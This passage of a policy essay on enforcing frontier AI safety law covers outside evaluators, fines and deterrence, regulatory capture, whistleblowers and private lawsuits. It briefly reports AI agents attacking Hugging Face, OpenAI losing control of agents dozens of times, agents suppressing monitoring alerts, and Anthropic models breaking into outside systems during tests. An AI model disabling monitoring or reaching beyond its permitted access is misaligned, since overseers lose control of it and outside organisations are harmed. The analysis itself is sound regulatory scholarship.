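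In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." But six isn't especially few relative to the number of employees. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or 4,000 for every OCC examiner. Six evaluators would match that ratio at a company with 24,000 employees, and Anthropic is almost certainly smaller than that.

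Krell's objection is stronger if we consider the amount of material to review instead of the number of employees. AI agents can produce far more records than any team could read. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. An evaluator that uses a developer's own model for this work also has to consider whether the model might overlook its own misbehaviour.

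### Scoring the METR arrangement

The table scores METR's embedded work at Anthropic from 0 (the developer controls the decision) to 3 (the developer has no control over it). The scores are judgements, and they measure independence rather than the quality of METR's research.

| Decision | METR at Anthropic | Score | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | Anthropic | 0 | A public body assigns evaluators |
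| Who pays | Donors, though Anthropic supplies access and tokens | 2 | A central fund with guaranteed access |
| What it may see | Nearly what an employee can see, with exceptions that Anthropic set | 1 | A legal right to demand safety records |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions that it can dispute publicly | 2 | An independent reviewer decides on redactions |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the first decision affects the others. METR has its own money and can publish its objections, but no law requires Anthropic to keep hosting it. Apollo's work at OpenAI would score no better on selection and worse on publication, since OpenAI has to confirm much of what employees say before Apollo can use it.

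Random assignment would give evaluators the most protection, but it may have to wait until more organisations can do the work. Until then, a public body could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators after hearing any objections from the developer about security or conflicts of interest.

Legislators could also make it harder to drop an evaluator quietly. When an American public company changes its financial auditor, it has to tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements about its accounts. The departing auditor must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's explanation. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could still replace a poor evaluator, but it would have to explain why, and the evaluator could dispute the explanation.

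## Setting penalties and limiting the freedom not to enforce

An evaluator that disputes a developer's explanation in public may embarrass the company, but embarrassment is a weak deterrent when breaking the rule was profitable. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

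Suppose a developer can make an extra $150 million in profit by skipping tests that its safety framework requires and releasing a model three weeks early.

A penalty is imposed only if someone discovers the breach, the enforcer decides to act, and the enforcer wins. If the probabilities of these steps are 50%, 60% and 80%, the overall chance is 24% and the penalty must exceed $625 million. If the enforcer becomes half as likely to act, the necessary penalty doubles to $1.25 billion, and if it never acts, no penalty is large enough to deter the breach.

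Problems with AI systems are hard to discover, even for the companies that develop them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). SB 315 in Illinois would require outside audits, which could deter more violations by making them more likely to be discovered, even if the fines stayed the same.

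### Maximum fines compared with revenue

The table shows what the maximum fines would mean for a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue | Chance of a penalty needed to deter a $150 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | One fine can't deter it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 or 24 minutes | One fine can't deter it |
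| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, or $1.95 billion | 7.7% |

Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four kinds of breach that the California fine covers: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York also cut its maximums tenfold, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

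These cuts mattered less than they seem to, because $10 million is only 81 minutes of revenue. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines for repeat violations of up to 30% of the cost of a model's computing power. If that cost were $500 million, the maximum fine would be $150 million. Even a fine that large would deter the early release only if it were certain.

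The European maximum fine is large enough to matter to any developer. Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a company that withholds information or refuses access to its model, so a developer can't escape a large fine by obstructing the investigation. But the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the fine, so a developer should expect to pay less than the maximum.

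### What the comparison leaves out

A small fine can become a large one if the court counts many violations. California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts 100 days is one violation or 100. If each day counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would rise from $1 million to $100 million, so a legislature should specify in the statute how violations are counted.

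Courts can also issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or stop doing it. An injunction that delayed the model in our example by three weeks would cancel the developer's gain without any fine. Courts can also make a company give up its profits from the violation, but this is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. With a 24% chance of losing the $150 million, the developer would lose $36 million on average and still profit from the violation.

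Comparing fines with revenue makes them look smaller than they are, because companies pay them out of profit. A developer with $65 billion in revenue and a 15% profit margin makes $9.75 billion a year, so a fine of $1.95 billion is 3% of its revenue but a fifth of its profit. A developer that is losing money has no profit to pay from, and a large fine could force it to raise more from investors. Even a very large fine may not worry a company's shareholders, though. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, about 23% of its profit for the previous year, and its share price rose on news of the settlement. Investors had expected the fine, and some had probably feared tighter limits on the business.

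Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that when American companies were caught falsifying their accounts, the damage to their reputations cost them over seven times as much as the legal penalties. But in a separate study of environmental violations, Karpoff found that companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which suggests almost no loss from reputation. This is probably because investors and customers punish a company that cheats them, but not one that harms strangers. An AI developer could therefore lose a lot of business by misleading its customers but very little by endangering people who never use its products, so fines matter most for dangers to those people.

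### The enforcement pyramid

Starting with the maximum fine would be a mistake in most cases. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an enforcer should begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice or a warning, and a few reach the top, where the company may lose its licence to operate.

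They argue that punishing every mistake wastes money and antagonises companies that would have complied anyway, while companies that don't intend to comply can exploit an enforcer that only persuades. Persuasion works better when a company knows the enforcer can escalate. The middle steps are important because an enforcer whose only penalty is shutting a company down will hardly ever use it, and the company knows this.

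| Step | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | Informal dialogue | Meetings and letters |
| Demand information | Formal request | Subpoena, under the attorney general's general powers |
| Examine the model | Commission can evaluate it | No such power |
| Require changes | Commission can require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model | No such power |
| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation |

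The European law provides all the steps. In California, SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so the attorney general has to rely on other state laws to get a court to order a developer to change how it works.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised a serious weakness in the pyramid. Officials and companies learn to cooperate through repeated dealings, which is also how capture develops. A captured enforcer can stay at the bottom of the pyramid for years and call this patience. The Office of Thrift Supervision could have described its leniency towards Washington Mutual as persuasion until the bank collapsed.

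Legislators can make tougher action the default for repeated breaches. For example, the law could let the enforcer give a warning the first time a developer misses a reporting deadline. If the developer missed another within two years, the enforcer would have to seek a fine unless its head published a reason not to.

### Triggers that oblige an enforcer to act

American banking law goes further. During the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. Many made riskier loans instead, and cleaning up the industry cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs its losses) falls below fixed levels.

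A bank that falls below the minimum must submit a plan for raising capital and faces limits on its growth. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets or less, the regulator must normally close it within 90 days. The regulator can take a different course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees and the regulator documents why that course is better.

The results have been mixed. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that after the law passed, banks raised their capital without making riskier loans to compensate, as the law's supporters had hoped, although the strong economy of the 1990s also helped. The 2008 crisis was a harder test. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that every bank that failed after going through the process because of low capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to their size, these banks caused losses similar to those of failed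 banks that had never gone through the process.

The main problem was that capital falls only after bad loans have damaged the bank. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until shortly before it collapsed in 2023. Officials can also tamper with the measurement. In May 2008 an official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let the bank IndyMac record an $18 million payment from its parent company as if it had arrived in March, which kept IndyMac in the highest category. It failed two months later.

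A trigger also doesn't limit an agency's discretion if the agency can decide what sets it off. A 1977 law required the Mine Safety and Health Administration to impose tougher measures on any mine with a "pattern of violations", but let the agency define a pattern. The agency didn't put any mine in this category until 2011, after an explosion in April 2010 killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. A computer error had kept that mine off the agency's list of candidates for a warning.

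An AI law should itself define the events that trigger mandatory enforcement, and they should be events that the enforcer and the developer can't easily conceal. One trigger could be a model's unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, because the victim may have its own records. A missing safety framework is even easier to verify. A test score would be a worse trigger, because the developer often runs the test and may influence the result.

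The enforcer's duty should be to investigate and reach a decision, not to punish automatically. Automatic fines would give developers another reason to hide incidents and would treat accidents like deliberate recklessness. Investigating every incident could still require many staff. If a developer reported 80 incidents in a year and each investigation took one person three months, the enforcer would need 20 people for that company alone. It would be reasonable to require full investigations only for incidents that affected outsiders, and shorter checks for the rest.

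### Published reasons and deadlines

American courts rarely force an agency to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the courts to make the FDA act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Agencies have to choose between cases, and judges are badly placed to know how an agency should use its staff.

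But the court added that Congress can limit an agency's discretion by telling it when to act. Ten years earlier, in *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, the court had considered a law that required the Secretary of Labor to sue over certain violations in union elections. It held that a Secretary who decided not to sue had to give the person who complained a statement of reasons. An AI law could likewise require a written explanation whenever the enforcer closes an investigation of a frontier developer.

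When the enforcer drops a case, it should have to say whether it found no breach, lacked evidence, accepted the company's promise to change, or had too few staff to continue, rather than give a vague explanation such as "after careful consideration". Researchers could then count how often it gave each reason, and for which companies. The enforcer could leave out trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but it should still have to name the duty that the company might have broken.

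Without a deadline, an enforcer can avoid explaining its decision by never closing the case. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and some have continued for years. But a strict deadline can rush officials into a decision, as seems to have happened with the drug reviews described earlier. A safer rule would let a case stay open after a year if the enforcer tells the legislature what work remains and when it expects to finish. A company then couldn't win its case by delaying until the deadline passed.

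### The complaints about OpenAI under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or escaping their control, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

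OpenAI wrote the framework, so accepting its interpretation would give it even more control over its own duties. Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. This would encourage developers to write clearly, though some might respond by promising less.

By September the Midas Project had alleged at least three breaches by OpenAI that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published none of these levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

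OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to severe risks. It said the new document explained how its practices matched the legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control separately.

This dispute should be easier to settle than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general could ask OpenAI for the twelve ratings, four for each release. If they exist, the remaining question is whether OpenAI had to publish them. If they don't, OpenAI will have to explain why its other assessments were enough. Even if a court counted each missing rating as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $12 million. No court had ruled on any of the complaints by early December.

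### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

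The two reported claims rest on laws older than SB 53. One alleges unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and the other alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The state has much more to gain from its requests for injunctions and for the profits from the alleged misconduct. Bonta may have chosen the older laws because they let him ask a court to change how OpenAI tests its models.

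OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and its published technical and independent reports. The complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A court setting a penalty should give OpenAI some credit for its candour, to avoid discouraging such disclosures.

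### The European and federal investigations

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks about compliance.

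In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents they'd had and which had occurred in Europe. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both as early as that month, according to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026). Opening proceedings would be another step up the pyramid, but it wouldn't establish that either company had broken the law.

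The companies have a serious legal defence, because the incidents happened during testing and some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't cover testing but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's interpretation, even a fine of 3% of turnover won't deter careless testing. The EU would then have to amend the law to cover models before release.

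The FTC has said much less. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, but hadn't said whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC had announced no case by early December.

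The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was for breaking an order issued seven years earlier. An AI developer could therefore profit from a first deception and pay no civil penalty, unless it had also broken a more specific law.

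### Capture, caution or too few staff?

An enforcer may bring few cases because it is captured, but also because its lawyers are careful or its budget is tiny. Three enforcers could each know of 100 breaches and bring eight cases for these different reasons. Looking at where in the process cases are dropped helps to tell the reasons apart.

| | Too few staff | Very cautious | Captured leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
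| Breaches it knows of | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations opened | 12 | 80 | 80 |
| Cases that staff recommend | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Cases that leaders approve | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An understaffed enforcer never examines most breaches, while a cautious one examines them but wants very strong evidence before recommending a case. Captured leaders reject most of the cases their staff want to bring. These rejections don't prove capture, because the staff may have recommended weak cases, but an investigator can use them to decide which files to read.

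Capture that affects the staff too won't show up in the numbers, because inspectors who share the industry's outlook recommend few cases and their agency looks cautious. To check for this, an auditor could give outside lawyers a random sample of closed files with the company names removed, and ask which ones they would have pursued. It would also help to compare how the agency treats different companies, since an agency that is merely cautious should be as lenient with a small start-up as with a company that has friends in government.

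More funding would also test whether a shortage of staff was the main problem. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). If new staff lead to more cases against small companies but none against large ones, the shortage wasn't the main problem.

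The Commission's record on online platforms shows how hard this judgement can be. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it has opened over a dozen investigations under the Digital Services Act since 2023 and reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation, but has fined only AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to improve the services rather than hand out fines.

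A recent case fits that defence. According to Hindustan Times' *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, the Commission closed part of an investigation of Meta without a fine after the company agreed to make it easier to report illegal content. Three days later it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which an enforcer captured by Meta would be unlikely to do.

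But the Commission also has a political reason to hold back. President Trump threatened retaliatory tariffs after it fined Google €890 million in July, and European regulators face intense American pressure to reduce enforcement against platforms, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. This pressure could also protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both American, even if no company is behind it. If the Commission drops its questions to them, it should publish its legal reasons, because otherwise outsiders won't be able to tell whether the companies' lawyers persuaded it or it was worried about tariffs.

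California had a strong motive to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times notes that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, four months after the attack, which is good evidence that the company hasn't captured his office.

It doesn't answer OpenAI's complaint that he singled the company out. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into other organisations during tests, and California hasn't announced a lawsuit against it. The cases may differ enough to justify the difference in treatment, since about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. If the law required California to investigate every such break-in and publish its reasons for closing a case, OpenAI could check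 whether Anthropic was treated the same way.

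## Protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders a role

OpenAI might use an enforcer's published reasons to check that Anthropic wasn't treated better, but neither company would complain if the enforcer were too lenient with both. Someone outside the relationship between regulator and firm has to make that complaint. Employees can reveal what a developer hid from the enforcer, and outside groups can challenge what the enforcer chose to overlook.

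### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite also used *Responsive Regulation* to expand a proposal they had published as an article in 1991. Under "tripartism", a public-interest group joins the regulator and the firm as a third party with three rights:

- It sees all the information the regulator has.
- It has a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

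The proposal responds to the dilemma that cooperation often achieves more than strict enforcement, but the conditions that encourage it also encourage capture. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they were more likely to cooperate with companies if they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. An AI regulator could easily meet all four conditions.

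Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the problem with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. The table shows how much pollution the company in the example removes each year and what compliance and penalties cost it.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

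If the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the regulator can encourage cooperation by being flexible with a company that cooperates and strict with one that evades. But suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. Being strict with an evading company then gains the public $1 million and costs the company $2 million. A regulator that cares more than half as much about the company's costs as about the public's gain will tolerate the evasion, so the company will keep evading. Compared with cooperation, the public loses $2 million a year and the company saves only $1 million.

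Some concern for the company's costs is useful because it stops the regulator from demanding expensive extras when the company already cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", although it isn't capture under the usual definitions because the public benefits.

Tripartism makes harmful capture more expensive because a company has to win over every party that can bring a case, not just the regulator. Suppose that avoiding a case is worth $50 million to a developer and that winning over each party costs $20 million. If only the regulator can sue, the developer gains $30 million by buying it off. If two other groups can also sue, the developer loses $10 million by buying off all three.

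Some groups will also refuse any offer. If each group has a 20% chance of being incorruptible, the chance that at least one is incorruptible is 36% with two groups and 67% with five. If even one group refuses, the company has wasted whatever it spent on the others.

### Who guards the group?

A company could still win over a group's leaders, and it could do the same to any group appointed to watch them. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making both the group and its leaders easy to replace. Rival groups compete for the seat, members can vote out their leaders, and people can form a new group if the existing ones have been won over. Members therefore need to know what their representatives agreed to. Most won't read the reports, but a few readers are enough to alert the rest.

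A group might instead be too aggressive and sue a company that is cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that excluding groups makes this more likely. A group that can't tell whether a company is cooperating is better off attacking every time, and leaders without real influence can offer their supporters only symbolic victories.

The evidence on giving workers and outside groups a role in enforcement is mixed. Scholz found that American workplace safety enforcement was less effective in states where workers filed more complaints, though poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. Joseph Rees found that joint safety committees of workers and managers settled most problems quickly, often without needing to consult the regulations, but that managers sometimes dominated when the two sides disagreed. Ayres and Braithwaite think the research suggests that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger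 problem than zealous ones.

*Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that supporters of giving outsiders a role in regulation underestimate the subtle ways interest groups influence it. *Empowering Stakeholders* would limit experiments with outside representatives to cases where the representatives are accountable to the people they represent. This is hard to arrange in AI. Workers can vote out a union safety representative, but a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety usually has donors instead of voting members, and it claims to speak for the whole public.

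Secrecy makes accountability even harder, because much of what an AI regulator knows could help attackers or competitors. A group's representative would have to keep secrets from the people who are supposed to judge their work. One compromise is to give a group the seat for a fixed term and require the group to publish its votes and objections, even when it can't publish the evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves wrote that tripartism was "not a practical proposal ready for implementation".

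### Three approaches to protecting whistleblowers

A group with all three rights would still know only what the regulator knew, so it would need employees to reveal what a developer had hidden. The table compares California's SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive as it applies to AI, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

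| | California SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report lawbreaking | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others, as well as relatives at risk of retaliation | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Violations of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security against theft |
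| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| What the worker must prove | The report contributed to the retaliation | They made a report and then suffered harm | The report contributed to the retaliation |
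| What the employer must prove | It would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence | It had other, justified grounds | It would have acted anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Main remedies | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 lets some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, but it sets a high threshold. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify. The law also leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, whom developers often use for safety testing.

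The European directive protects more people, but only if they report a suspected breach of EU law. A report that a developer is ignoring a serious danger may still qualify, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to control systemic risks. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the danger is imminent.

The federal bill would protect contractors and has no 50-death threshold. But CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal proposals as stalled in January, and the bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless it passes first.

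California fines a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which a company with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in about every five seconds. Court orders are a much better deterrent. According to the statute's text on FindLaw (2026), a judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A court could protect a whistleblower's job while the case continues.

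### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Safety researchers value visible reasoning because it can show that a model is planning something harmful. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones.

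OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of passing secret model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security officers found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

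Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. He was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Accused of communicating improperly with METR, he replied that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, 2026).

Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't see. He says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

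OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' public letter didn't mention, and denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It said that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox wasn't itself the problem.

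The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't identified the information it says the researchers mishandled. It may have legal reasons for keeping this private, but it hasn't given outsiders anything to check. The disappearing messages could have concealed a leak, though Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

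OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's requests to host outside evaluators, keep models monitorable and allow open discussion of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is better evidence that the company didn't use the dismissals to end their relationship, although METR had wanted a broader role.

### Would the law protect the researchers?

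All three researchers worked on safety, so they would probably count as covered employees under SB 53. The law wouldn't protect their messages to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients. They would have to rely on the warnings they gave inside OpenAI. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify if the executive had authority over him.

They would also need reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of SB 53. The dangers SB 53 covers include a model escaping its developer's control, and a model with hidden reasoning might be harder to control. But OpenAI could argue that a proposal about future designs was too general. The researchers' case would be stronger if they had warned that a particular model was unsafe or that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its safety framework.

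If a court accepted that the warnings were protected, the researchers would have to show that they probably contributed to the dismissals. The researchers could use the timing, managers' messages, and evidence that OpenAI had tolerated Signal chats by employees who hadn't criticised it. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. If the judge thought this was only slightly more likely than not, OpenAI would lose. Its best evidence would be written policies, records of the violations, and earlier cases in which it fired people for similar conduct.

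The federal bill would make it easier to show that the danger qualified, but it doesn't list outside evaluators as recipients either. The European directive would put more of the burden of proof on OpenAI, but it would probably do little for employees in California. It too requires that the report go through an approved route, and the report must concern a breach of EU law.

None of these laws was designed for an employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and require those evaluators to keep genuine trade secrets confidential. It could also require developers to give staff written rules on what they may share, as the three researchers asked OpenAI to do. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct.

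### Private lawsuits

The American Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter when the government fails to act. In 1992 Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, a waste company that was releasing too much mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw asked the state regulator to sue it first, because a diligent government case would block the private one. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the regulator settled with the company for $100,000 the day before Friends of the Earth could sue.

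A federal judge found that the state hadn't prosecuted diligently and let the private case proceed. He later imposed a penalty of $405,800. This was less than half of the roughly $1.1 million that Laidlaw had gained by breaking its permit, but four times what the regulator had accepted.

SB 53 allows only the attorney general to seek penalties, so a watchdog group that finds a violation can complain but can't sue under that law. Congress could give watchdog groups a right to sue, but federal courts also require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury. In Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw, the group met this requirement because its members had stopped using a river over concerns about pollution. Someone who only fears that an AI model might escape would probably not meet it.

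Private enforcement can also attract people who want a settlement more than a safer product. If fighting a lawsuit costs $2 million, a developer may pay $1 million to settle even a hopeless claim. *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) suggests that fees for successful private prosecutions could help where the state lacks capacity, but such fees also make weak lawsuits more tempting. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, gives private plaintiffs a quarter of any penalty. In 2017, about three-quarters of the money from private settlements went to lawyers' fees and costs.

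An AI law could limit this by requiring 60 days' notice to the attorney general and making plaintiffs pay the developer's costs if a claim is baseless. But it should still let a private case proceed if the government's own case looks like a favour to the company, as one did in South Carolina.

### Freedom of information

Public records can provide evidence of influence that is otherwise hard to find. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by the Californian utility PG&E exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people. The city later sued the state's utilities regulator for its correspondence with PG&E. The emails it obtained in 2014 showed that officials were on friendly terms with the company they were supposed to be investigating. Within months PG&E disclosed that its executives had lobbied over which judge would hear one of its cases, and it fired three of them. The regulator's president then announced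 that he would step down.

In 2023, TIME used the same method to obtain European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had privately argued against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. These documents help with the third step of the capture test, identifying what a company did to change a policy, but they don't show that OpenAI's lobbying caused the final wording.

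Developers reasonably fear that wider access would expose trade secrets, and some technical details could help attackers remove a model's safeguards. Companies might also tell the regulator less. A law can reduce these risks by treating correspondence about policy and enforcement differently from technical files. An email asking an official to delay an investigation rarely contains a model's design, so the agency could remove any sensitive passages and publish it after the case closes.

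### Legislative hearings

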